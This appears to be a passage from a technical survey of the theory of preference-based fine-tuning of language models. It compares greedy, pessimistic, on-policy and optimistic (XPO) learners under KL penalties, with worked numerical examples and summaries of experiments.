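Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for offline learning. The data need to cover only the reference policy's answers, because every candidate optimum is close to that policy. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/gap, instead of the usual 1/gap². With 1,000 candidate rewards and data drawn from the reference policy, their bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 with 95% confidence after about 120,000 comparisons at β = 1, but 78 trillion at β = 0.1. The number actually needed may be far lower in both cases.

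### Preferences without a reward

The same argument works when no reward explains the preferences. With a KL penalty on both players, the equilibrium policy satisfies

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats π*)/β) / Z.

An answer's win rate replaces its reward and always lies between 0 and 1, so the limits on the policy hold without any assumption about the size of the rewards. The learner fits a preference model and plays the equilibrium of the game defined by that model. When preferences form a cycle, it therefore doesn't keep switching to whichever answer beats the last one. Because it chooses answers at random according to the equilibrium, it also keeps collecting comparisons of every pair.

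Regret is the total shortfall against the toughest opponent. Wu and colleagues prove that it grows logarithmically in T, whereas an earlier result by Ye and colleagues implied √T growth. The constant is much larger than under Bradley–Terry, because an error in the preference model changes both the learner's policy and its estimate of the best reply to that policy. The factor in the proof scales as exp(9/β)/β³, which is about 10⁴² at β = 0.1.

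### Simulations at strong penalties

Wu and colleagues compared the greedy learner with optimistic ones on a small problem with six possible answers, randomly drawn prompts and β = 1. Over five runs, the regret curves had nearly the same shape, though the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher. The greedy learner also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. At these values exp(1/β) is at most about 20, so the experiments don't test the range where the theory predicts problems for the greedy learner.

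The stated β may also make the penalty look stronger than it was. Each reward is a sum of 25 products of three random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average reward is about 3 unless the code rescales it. In Kang's instance of this test, the best answer led by 1.9 on average.

### When only the top-ranked answer matters

Recovering the whole regularised policy requires getting the probability of every answer right, including the poor ones. Kang argues that many applications need only the best answer, for instance when a reward model picks one of several drafts. Kang defines temperature-zero regret as the true reward of the best answer minus the true reward of the answer the fitted reward ranks first. If three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and fitted rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the temperature-zero regret is zero, although the fitted policy would be far from the regularised optimum.

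Kang's learner draws both answers from its current policy, and its total expected temperature-zero regret stays bounded however long it runs. In offline learning from the reference policy's answers, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Halving the error bound therefore takes a fixed number of additional comparisons, whereas halving the bound of Wu and colleagues requires doubling the total number of comparisons.

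The proof works because choosing the wrong top answer requires a large error in the fitted rewards. Under Kang's conditions, the regret of a candidate reward is either zero or above some fixed level. Every candidate above that level predicts the judge's choices measurably worse than the true reward. The probability that such a candidate still fits the data best falls exponentially as data accumulates, and these probabilities add up to a finite total.

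The theorem requires the true reward to belong to a compact class, which for a neural network roughly means that the weights are bounded and small changes in them change the rewards only slightly. For almost every prompt, the best answer's reward must exceed that of every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The reference policy must also be able to produce the best answer, because the learner selects only from such answers.

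The margin has to hold for every candidate reward, not just the true one. Kang proves that two candidates have the same top answers if their rewards differ everywhere by less than half the margin. In a continuous family of rewards, such as those a neural network produces as its weights vary, a chain of steps this small connects any two candidates, so they all have the same top answers and the learner has nothing to find out. The theorem is therefore informative only for clearly separated candidates, such as a finite list.

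Kang defends the margin by arguing that people cannot reliably notice very small differences in quality. But a reply and a trivial rewording of it are about equally good, which also violates the margin condition unless the two count as one answer.

The results may still hold approximately outside these conditions. Kang's simulations violated the margin condition because they used a continuous family of rewards that included one rating all answers equally. In 200 simulated offline datasets, as the number of comparisons n rose from 100 to 1,000, an exponential decline fitted the error better than a 1/n decline (R² of 0.88 versus 0.66).

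### Rare answers and finite totals

Kang's guarantees do not make rare answers easier to learn about. In the two-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives the better answer 0.19% of the time, and the learner must choose between the true rewards, 1 and 1/2, and the same rewards swapped. To bring the expected error below 0.01, the offline theorem requires about 9 billion comparisons. A direct calculation shows that 33,000 are enough, but nearly all of those compare the worse answer with itself.

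The online case can be far worse. With the same two candidates and β = 0.02, the first comparison is almost certainly between two copies of the worse answer, which leaves the candidates tied. If the learner then adopts the swapped rewards, its policy gives the better answer about 3 times in 100 trillion. The first informative comparison takes about 19 trillion rounds on average, and the expected total regret is more than 9 trillion. The theorem guarantees that this total is finite, but no real learner would run long enough to benefit.

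### Small β and the exponential factor

Wu and colleagues' bound is compatible with the passive learner's failure for the same reason. Even with the smaller factor in their main text, exp(1/β), the constant rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. A learner can go billions of rounds without progress and still satisfy a bound that large. Their theorem describes how regret grows in the long run at a fixed β, but the counterexample concerns how long the learner can take to start improving when β is small.

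Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the exponential factor. The argument behind the counterexample shows that it cannot, at least for a greedy learner that may break ties in any way. Let the true rewards be 1 and 0, let the only other candidate assign both answers the same reward, and let the reference policy give the better answer with probability exp(−1/(2β)). If the learner keeps the second candidate when the two are tied, its policy remains the reference policy until it samples the better answer. With probability roughly 37%, this takes more than ½ · exp(1/(2β)) rounds, which is 74 rounds at β = 0.1 and 36 billion at β = 0.02. The gap stays at about 0.5 throughout those rounds.

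Optimism does remove the factor, at least when the learner sees rewards. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied UCB, the optimistic method described earlier, with a KL penalty added. With K answers, its regret grows as (K/β) · log² T, apart from smaller factors, and they prove that any method's worst-case regret is at least of order (K/β) · log T. If β is so small that 1/β exceeds √(T/K), regret grows as √(KT), much as it would without the penalty.

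In the two-answer example, this learner starts by scoring both answers 1, the maximum. The worse answer's score falls as the learner tries it, while the untried answer keeps its score. If the learner plans for a million rounds, it gives the two answers equally often after about 250 trials of the worse one, whatever β is. The passive learner would typically wait more than 100,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

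Greedy learning can still have the better guarantee when the penalty β is strong. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* shows that the greedy bound has exp(2/β) where the optimistic bound has the eluder dimension d. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the greedy bound is lower when exp(2/β) is less than d. If d is 1,000, β must be above about 0.29.

### Which β developers use

Li and Yan report that the best value for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons in 2022, was about 0.01 to 0.02. Xie and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments. These values are well below the range of 1/3 to 1 in the greedy simulations.

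The effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, so when rewards range from 0 to r_max, the factor exp(1/β) becomes exp(r_max/β). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the rewards is set by how often the judge prefers one answer to another. If the judge prefers the best answer to the worst 99% of the time, the rewards span a range of about 4.6, and the factor is about 9 × 10¹⁹ at β = 0.1 and about 10¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.02. If a developer rescales the fitted rewards before training, the same β has a different effect, so the figures for different projects are not directly comparable.

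At these values, the theorem cannot explain why greedy training works for language models. A better explanation may be that the reference policy gives the optimum's answers much more often than the worst case allows. In the two-answer example at β = 0.02, the optimum gives the better answer 518 times as often as the reference policy does, while the theorem allows for a ratio of 5 × 10²¹. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that when the penalty is strong relative to the amount of data, the gap that an offline learner can guarantee from n observed rewards is at least roughly proportional to this ratio divided by n. The ratio can stay small even when each good reply is rare, as long as good replies are common as a group.

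### An optimum close to the starting point

The values of β that make the greedy guarantee strong also keep the optimal policy near the reference policy. Suppose one good answer has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good answer 1% of the time.

| β | exp(1/β) | Optimum's chance of giving the good answer | Gap of a learner that never leaves the reference policy |
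|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.171 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 0.530 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | over 99.9% | 0.898 |

At β = 1, a learner could ignore every comparison, keep the reference policy, and still be within 0.007 of the regularised optimum. More generally, for rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that the reference policy is within 1/(8β) of that optimum, or 0.125 at β = 1. Low regularised regret under a strong penalty is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found a good policy. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

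Whether the regularised optimum should count as optimal depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the developer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example because it keeps the text coherent when judges rate only style, then a policy that gives the good answer 2.7% of the time may be the best compromise. If the penalty only guards against errors in the fitted reward, the reason for it weakens as comparisons accumulate. A fixed β would then keep the policy close to the reference even after the learner knew which answer was best. Temperature-zero regret avoids this problem because it ranks answers by reward alone. But the learner still has to find the top-ranked answer, which may rarely appear among drafts from the reference policy.

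A guarantee for the regularised objective can be converted into one for the true reward. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) does this for the greedy algorithm under one family of general preferences. For ordinary rewards, a policy falls short of the highest true reward by at most its regularised gap plus the β · log(1/p) derived earlier, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving the best answer. Reducing the second term requires a smaller β, which increases the exponential factor in the bound on the first. When p is 1%, setting β = 0.02 keeps the second term below 0.1, but the factor exp(2/β) from the proof is then about 3 × 10⁴³.

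## Old comparisons against fresh comparisons from the current policy

If a developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons and the fitted reward overrates an answer, the policy moves towards it, and no new judgments show that the answer is poor. A learner that keeps collecting comparisons can correct the mistake.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a developer compares 100 answers with one reference answer. Ninety are as good as the reference, and each has 100 comparisons. The other ten have a reward 1 lower, and each has only four comparisons. Each of these ten has a 6% chance of winning at least three comparisons, so there is a 47% chance that at least one of them does. An answer that wins at least three of four gets a fitted reward of at least log 3, or 1.1. The luckiest of the ninety typically wins about 62 of its 100 comparisons, for a fitted reward of 0.5. The top-scoring answer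 is therefore one of the ten worse answers almost half the time.

A reward model that is accurate for most answers can still mislead a policy, because maximising the fitted reward favours answers whose reward is most overestimated. These large overestimates are most common among answers with few comparisons. The fitted reward then keeps rising during training while the quality of the answers starts to fall, which developers call reward over-optimisation. Xiong and colleagues explain that the fitted and true rewards agree while the policy still gives answers like those in the data, and diverge as its answers become less like them.

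More data may not help if it covers the same answers. A million more comparisons on the ninety well-tested answers would still leave the other ten with four each. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) constructed a problem with four answers in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to.

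### Pessimism

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging each answer by the lowest value that the data reasonably allow. In the example, the learner could use the lowest win rate at which a record at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. This rate is 40% for an answer that won all four of its comparisons and 52% for one that won 62 out of 100, so the learner would choose the well-tested answer.

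Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their learner finds the best-fitting weights, then scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any weights within a statistical margin of that fit. It picks the policy with the highest score. On the four-answer problem, its loss after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the data need to cover only the best policy. Poor coverage of the others does no harm, because it only lowers their scores.

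A pessimistic learner avoids the uncertain answers that a learner with an exploration bonus would try, but both have to measure uncertainty relative to something. Xiong and colleagues show that if a pessimistic learner measures it relative to the reference policy's average features, the new policy is, with high probability, no worse than the reference policy, even with poor data. Neural networks have no exact formula for this uncertainty, so developers use substitutes, such as training five reward models and subtracting a multiple of the variance of their scores. Christiano and colleagues used similar disagreement between reward models to choose pairs for the judge.

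### Why a KL penalty is not enough

Zhu and colleagues suggested that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy already provides some pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it provides too little. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability p, the penalty for a policy that always gives that answer is β · log(1/p). When p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the answer appears in about a hundredth as many comparisons, but the penalty only doubles, from 4.6β to 9.2β.

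They give an example with four answers and n comparisons between samples from the reference policy:

- A safe answer has reward 1/2, and the reference policy gives it half the time.
- An excellent answer has reward 1 and probability 1/(2n).
- A worthless answer has reward 0 and also has probability 1/(2n).
- A common poor answer has reward 0 and takes up the remaining probability.

The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the excellent and worthless answers. With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither of these answers appears in the data. If neither appears, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

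Huang and colleagues propose χPO, a version of DPO that strengthens the KL penalty by adding a multiple of the chi-squared divergence. For a policy that always gives one answer, this divergence is (1/p − 1)/2, where p is the answer's reference probability. It rises about a hundredfold when p falls from 1% to 0.01%, roughly as fast as the data on that answer shrinks. Apart from limiting extreme values, χPO changes the DPO formula only by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability.

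The table shows the results in the example when both methods choose the wrong reward function.

| β | DPO's chance of the worthless answer | DPO's average true reward | χPO's chance of the worthless answer | χPO's average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The reference policy's average reward is 0.25, so at β = 0.05 DPO makes the policy much worse than it was before training. If the learner had chosen the right reward function, DPO would have earned 0.98, so with even odds of choosing correctly, guessing doesn't reduce the average reward. Guessing becomes harmful on average when there are many untested answers and only one of them is good, which is the more realistic case.

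A larger β protects DPO here, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference policy when the fitted reward is right. In a related example with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β avoids both problems. With constant probability, DPO's loss is at least proportional to 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. A loss proportional to 1/log n takes a million comparisons to fall to half its value at 1,000, while one proportional to 1/√n takes 4,000.

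χPO's guarantee has its own weaknesses. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R_max), where R_max is the highest possible reward, and the best β depends on how well the data cover the policy that the developer hopes to match, which is usually unknown. Huang and colleagues also prove that no offline method can have a comparable guarantee for general preferences, where data that cover the best policy alone are not enough.

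In a test on summarising online posts, with β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, a standard setting, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO had 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four. χPO's stronger penalty mainly protected against bad settings and helped little at good ones.

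A pessimistic method can find the best policy that the data cover, which earns 0.5 in the example. The data don't distinguish the excellent answer from the worthless one, so the method cannot find the excellent answer.

### How each batch improves the next

Fresh comparisons can widen coverage. Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, the online version of DPO that draws both answers in every pair from the current policy and has no exploration bonus. In their model, a policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of a weighted sum of the answer's features, and learning means finding the weights of the regularised optimum. They measure the distance between two policies as the distance between their weights.

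Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the optimum by any policy within distance r of it. Here coverage compares how much the two policies' answers vary in their features. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most exp(2r). The argument, which the paper calls the coverage improvement principle, has four steps:

1. The reference policy is within some distance R of the optimum, so its samples cover the optimum to within a factor of C(R).
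2. After a batch of n comparisons, the squared error in the weights is roughly proportional to C(R)/n. If n is large enough, the new policy is closer to the optimum than the reference policy was.
3. A closer policy has better coverage, so a second batch of the same size produces a smaller error.
4. As the process repeats, coverage approaches 1, and the error approaches what n comparisons sampled from the optimum itself would give.

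For example, suppose R = 5, C(r) equals its upper limit exp(2r), and each batch leaves an error of R · √(C(r)/n), ignoring the theorem's constants. With 300,000 comparisons per batch, three batches bring the error below 0.01.

| Batch | Coverage factor of the policy that produced it | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.0095 |

An offline learner has a coverage factor of 22,026 for all its data. With the same 900,000 comparisons, its error would be 0.78, and it would need about 5.5 billion to reduce that error to 0.01.

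Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline method that samples from the reference policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C is C(R) and ε is now the target error. On-policy DPO needs about C · ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 · C offline and 4.6 · C on-policy, ignoring constants. The on-policy figure holds only when C is large, because the method also needs about R²/ε² comparisons to reach the required precision. C is too small in the illustration, where R²/ε² is 250,000 and 4.6 · C is about 101,000.

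An error of 0.01 is also a strict target. Their theorem bounds the KL divergence from the optimum by the square of the error, so the suboptimality gap would be at most 0.0001 · β. A developer who accepted an error of 0.1 would need about 100 · C comparisons offline and 2.3 · C on-policy, ignoring the same constants and the precision requirement. That difference is still large, but far smaller than the difference at 0.01.

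Kim and colleagues show that the learner can use fewer comparisons than with equal batches by making the middle batches smaller, under a further condition on C(r) that the exponential limit satisfies. The first batch must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large for precision. In the illustration, batches of 100,000, 50,000 and 400,000, or 550,000 comparisons in total, also bring the error just below 0.01.

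### What the first batch requires

The theorem guarantees progress only if the first batch is larger than C, and C can be exponentially large. If rewards are around 1, R is about 1/β, and the upper limit on C, exp(2R), is 485 million at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.02. When the reference policy almost never gives the better answer, as in the two-answer example, new batches from it are no more useful than old ones. Fresh data speed up learning only after good answers start to appear.

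C may be much smaller than this limit when answers share features, because a common answer can then reveal the value of a rare one. The probability ratios can be enormous. Xiong and colleagues cite training in which the KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded 25, which means the new policy's answers were, on a geometric average, at least 72 billion times as likely as under the starting policy. That doesn't determine the feature-based C, which nobody has measured for such a run.

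The constants also multiply the required batch by about 2,800 when βR is 1, before any allowance for the number of features. The theorem also assumes that the optimum's answers vary in every feature. The required batch grows as this variation shrinks, and an optimum that gives one answer almost every time has very little variation. In the two-answer example at β = 0.02, this condition alone raises the required batch above 139 million, although a passive learner needs only about 1,500 rounds there. The theorem therefore explains why fresh data can help, but its numbers are little help in estimating how much data a real project needs.

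Kim and colleagues also give a method whose sample size doesn't depend on C. Before training, the learner computes a fixed distribution over prompts and answers, chosen so that comparisons drawn from it leave no answer's reward very uncertain. It then trains for two rounds, taking half its samples from this distribution and half from the current policy. The first round produces a policy that covers the optimum well, and the second reduces the error. With d features, each round needs about d · R²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound uses a slightly different measure of error.

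In the two-answer example, the fixed distribution gives each answer half the time. The learner would compare the better answer with the worse one in at least a quarter of all rounds, instead of once in 260. This exploration is planned in advance, with answers chosen to reduce uncertainty regardless of how rarely the reference policy gives them. But the method requires known features for every possible answer and a separate calculation for every prompt, which is impractical for a language model. The paper's experiments don't test it.

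### Measured differences

Kim and colleagues' experiments do compare ordinary on-policy and off-policy DPO. In one, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts, with a larger Pythia reward model as the judge. On-policy DPO collected new comparisons in each of five rounds, while off-policy DPO made five passes through the first round's comparisons. Over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, whereas the off-policy version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

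They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for length. The starting model scored 32.0%. Off-policy DPO reached 41.3% after three passes, and on-policy DPO scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds. Off-policy DPO achieved about 70% of on-policy DPO's total improvement. It scored slightly higher than on-policy DPO on three of the six tests of general ability (ARC, TruthfulQA and, by only 0.01 points, MMLU).

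These experiments don't isolate the benefit of fresh comparisons, because the on-policy learner also had more comparisons to learn from. Each on-policy round added new ones, while the off-policy learner reused one set.

Collecting data in rounds also requires choosing which policy the penalty is measured against. REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward instead of choices, penalises moving away from the previous round's policy. Kim and colleagues point out that the effects of the rounds accumulate, so five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.02. With more rounds, the policy approaches one that always gives the highest-scoring answer. A developer would want this if the reward is right and only reward matters, but it is not the regularised optimum. In their chat experiment, REBEL's score fell from 43.8% after three rounds to 42.9% after five, while a corrected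 version rose to 44.1%. The difference is small, and REBEL's β also changed between rounds.

### Old and new data together

Xiong and colleagues compared offline and online collection with the same number of judgments, using a 3-billion-parameter language model and a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 comparisons. A hybrid learner started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds. The hybrid learner's answers averaged a reward of 2.67 from the judge, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the averages were 2.46 for the hybrid learner and 1.71 for offline DPO.

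The same model supplied the training judgments and the final scores, which could favour the method that collected more of that model's judgments during training. But the hybrid learner also did better than offline DPO with GPT-4 as the judge, winning 42 of 100 comparisons, losing 13 and tying 45. Longer answers may account for a little of the gain, since the hybrid learner's answers averaged 263 in length and offline DPO's averaged 241.

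Xiong and colleagues describe this as a benefit of online exploration, but the result is better evidence for fresh data than for deliberate exploration, because the learner did not seek out uncertain answers. Each new pair contained one answer from the current policy and one from the starting policy.

Some of the benefit may not require new judgments. The same experiment included an offline method that fitted a reward model to the fixed comparisons, then used it to label newly generated answers. This method reached an average reward of 2.59, about 85% of the way from offline DPO's score to the hybrid learner's. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the reward model generalised better than the policy, so its labels were useful even though they contained no new information from the judge. They still prefer real judgments, because a fitted reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away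 from the data.

That offline method also moves in stages, for a reason similar to the coverage improvement principle. It generates candidate answers and rejects most of them so that the rest follow the distribution it wants to learn from. If the best answer's reward is 1 higher than a typical answer's and β is 0.1, the method would accept only about one candidate in 22,000 when going directly from the reference policy to the target. With eleven stages at gradually decreasing β, each stage could accept about 40%, because each policy is close to the next.

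In hybrid learning theory, the amount of exploration the learner needs depends on the old data. If the old comparisons cover the difference between the optimal policy and the reference policy well, the learner can compare its current policy with the reference policy, as in the experiment. The error then depends on the combined coverage of the old and new comparisons. Such a mixture is realistic, since the Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million public comparisons and added about 1.4 million of its own.

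If the old data cover the optimum poorly, the second answer has to come from a policy chosen for its uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues prove that, however poor the old data are, about d²/ε² comparisons are then enough to bring the suboptimality gap below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the rewards. The proof requires an exact measure of uncertainty, which is not available for a neural network. In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, they instead took the best-scoring of eight answers from the current policy. The model beat an offline DPO baseline after two rounds, but this method selects answers by their reward score, regardless of how uncertain their value is.

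## Exploratory preference optimization, an exploration bonus for language models

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), explores deliberately without measuring a neural network's uncertainty, which nobody can measure exactly. It adds one term to the DPO objective. They proved that it can find a near-optimal policy even when the reference policy rarely gives the best answer.

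### Optimism

XPO is based on optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view that the data still allow. Doing so either earns the learner a high reward or gives it evidence that the view is wrong. A greedy learner can get stuck on a worse answer because it never tries an answer it underrates. An optimistic learner instead errs by overrating answers, and it discovers those errors by trying them. When the data are fixed, the remedy is the opposite adjustment, pessimism, because the learner cannot test a favourable guess.

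The usual way to be optimistic is to add UCB's allowance for uncertainty to the fitted reward, as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) does. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses a bonus of about 1/√n for an answer that has appeared n times. A language model rarely writes the same long reply twice, so the method estimates n with a small neural network. Each time an answer appears, the method trains the network to predict a new set of random coin flips, scored +1 or −1. The network's best prediction is the average of the flips for that answer, which tends towards zero as they accumulate, so a small output indicates a familiar answer.

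XPO compares whole policies rather than computing an allowance for individual answers. Among policies that fit the preference data about equally well, it favours the one that implies the highest achievable value.

### The objective

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better, and add the result to the data.
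3. Switch to the policy π that minimises

α · Σ log π(reference sample) − Σ log P_π(winner beats loser).

The first sum, weighted by α, is the exploration bonus. It covers every answer drawn from the reference policy so far, and it lowers the total for policies that give those answers less often. The second sum covers every comparison. It is the ordinary DPO loss, because P_π is the Bradley–Terry probability with β · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) in place of each answer's reward. After the last round, the learner returns whichever of its policies has the highest regularised value, which it can estimate from separate validation data.

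Lowering the probability of familiar answers leaves more for the others, but the link to optimism is more precise than that. The earlier formula for the reward implied by a policy can be rearranged as

V = r(b) − β · log(π(b)/π_ref(b)),

where V = β · log Z is the highest regularised value achievable under that reward. Suppose b is a familiar answer and its reward is fixed. A policy that gives b less often then implies a higher V, because giving up b only makes sense if something better is available. The bonus favours policies that imply a high V, while the DPO loss penalises them if their implied rewards contradict the comparisons.

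In the two-answer example with β = 0.02, the familiar answer b has reward 0.5. The reference policy implies that both answers are equally good, so V is 0.5. The regularised optimum gives b only about once in 139 million attempts, which raises V by 0.375 to 0.875, the true value of the optimum.

### The two-answer problem again

In the first round, both answers are almost certainly b, so the comparison cannot distinguish the two policies. The bonus breaks the tie because the logarithm of b's probability is about −0.002 under the reference policy and −18.8 under the optimum. Any positive α therefore makes the learner switch to the optimum. In the second round, the current policy gives a, the reference policy gives b, and the judge compares them. The passive learner waits 260 rounds on average for its first comparison of a with b.

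The switch is the gamble described earlier, which loses 0.125 per round if both answers have reward 1/2. In that case, answer a would win only half its comparisons, and each comparison would favour the reference policy by an average of 0.031 in log-likelihood. The bonus favours the other policy by 18.75α per round. If α is above 0.00165, the bonus outweighs the evidence and the learner keeps the wrong policy. If α is 0.0001, the learner uses the wrong policy in about 6% of rounds, for an average loss of 0.008 per round.

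A small α has a drawback too. Even if a is better, it loses its first comparison 38% of the time. The learner then returns to the reference policy, and at α = 0.0001 the bonus takes about 150 rounds to make it try a again. The theorem sets α roughly in proportion to β/√T for a run of T rounds, so a longer run uses a weaker bonus.

Drawing the second answer from the reference policy matters here because a learner that drew both answers from its current policy would compare answer a with itself after switching. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both answers this way can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good answers well.

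### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 makes these assumptions:

- The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R_max.
- The regularised optimum is one of the N policies the learner can choose from.
- No policy raises or lowers an answer's reference probability by more than a factor of exp(V_max/β).

With a suitable α, the suboptimality gap after T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

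(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C · log(NT/δ) · log²T / T).

C is the coverability of the set of policies. Each sampling distribution μ has a largest ratio π(a)/μ(a) over all answers a and all policies π in the set, and C is the smallest value of that largest ratio over all choices of μ. Coverability measures coverage by the best data distribution, whereas earlier guarantees depended on coverage by the reference policy. The learner doesn't need to know the best distribution or sample from it.

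For a single prompt, C is the sum over all answers of the highest probability that any policy in the set gives that answer. In the two-answer problem, each of these probabilities is at most 1, so C is at most 2 for every β. By contrast, the largest ratio of the optimum's probabilities to the reference policy's is 518 at β = 0.02 and 72 billion at β = 0.005.

C is also about 2 in the example with 518 equally likely answers if the learner chooses only between the reference policy and the optimum. If it could also choose any policy that always gives the same one of the 518 answers, C would be 518, and the learner might have to try every answer. This dependence on the set of policies is a serious limitation for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token replies, and C could be that large if the model could learn to give any one of them every time. Xie and colleagues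 note that C can be much smaller when the policies are closely related or highly random. They also prove a more general version in which d replaces C if d features determine the rewards.

### Why the bonus works

The proof starts from an exact formula for the gap of any policy π. Let e(a) = β · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − r(a), the error in the reward that π implies for answer a, up to a constant. Then J(π*) − J(π) is the sum of two parts:

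- the average of β · log(π(a)/π*(a)) over the reference policy's answers
- the average of e over π's own answers, minus its average over the reference policy's answers.

The first part measures how far π understates the achievable value, and the second measures π's error in predicting how much better its own answers are than the reference policy's.

For the passive learner stuck at the reference policy, the first part is the entire gap of 0.374 and the second is zero. Its predictions are already correct for the pairs it usually gets, so more of those pairs cannot help. XPO's bonus keeps the first part small, and its comparisons reduce the second because each pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Coverability then limits how often a new policy can produce answers that all the earlier policies rarely produced.

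The bound is loose, even though it does not contain exp(1/β). In the two-answer problem, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 170 million rounds, ignoring the constant, whereas XPO itself switches to the better answer after one round at both β = 0.02 and β = 0.005. The guaranteed number of rounds barely changes with β, but a passive learner needs about 1,500 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 200 billion at β = 0.005. The guarantee therefore improves on passive sampling only when β is very small.

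The factor exp(2R_max) remains, and it becomes exp(4R_max) in the number of comparisons. exp(4R_max) is 55 when R_max is 1, and 98 million when R_max is 4.6, where a judge prefers the best answer to the worst 99% of the time. Xie and colleagues called this kind of dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen and colleagues later removed it by replacing the opponent in stages.

### The experiment

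In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model once with the bonus and once without it, for three rounds each, using another model as the judge. The table shows the scores after the third round. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Online DPO | XPO |
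|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 59.7 |

XPO outscored online DPO on seven of the paper's eleven benchmarks and scored lower on the other four. Xie and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and caution that separate training runs can differ by up to 3 to 4 percentage points on the chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's lead on either AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

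XPO was slightly behind on both chat benchmarks after the first round and ahead after the second. This would be expected if the bonus helps by changing which answers the next round collects, but it could also be chance. The bonus weight was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Turning it off at the end is reasonable because the final policy collects no more data, but any benefit from the bonus had to come from the first two rounds.

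The bonus was also very weak. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the DPO loss has a gradient on a reply's log-probability about 5,000 times as large as that of a bonus with weight 0.00001. A weak bonus can still matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that their own exploration bonuses worked about equally well at sizes from a millionth to a hundredth of the main training loss. Larger bonuses interfered with training, and smaller ones had no effect.

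The experiment also differed from the algorithm in Theorem 3.1 by drawing both answers from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn about, and it ran for very few rounds, only three. The published version, from 2025, adds a theorem for large batches. Part of its bound is proportional to V_max · C/T, however many comparisons each round collects. In the two-answer problem, that part is 0.25 after three rounds, ignoring constants, while a learner that never updates its policy has a gap of 0.374. The experiment therefore tests the bonus as a practical technique, and its results neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

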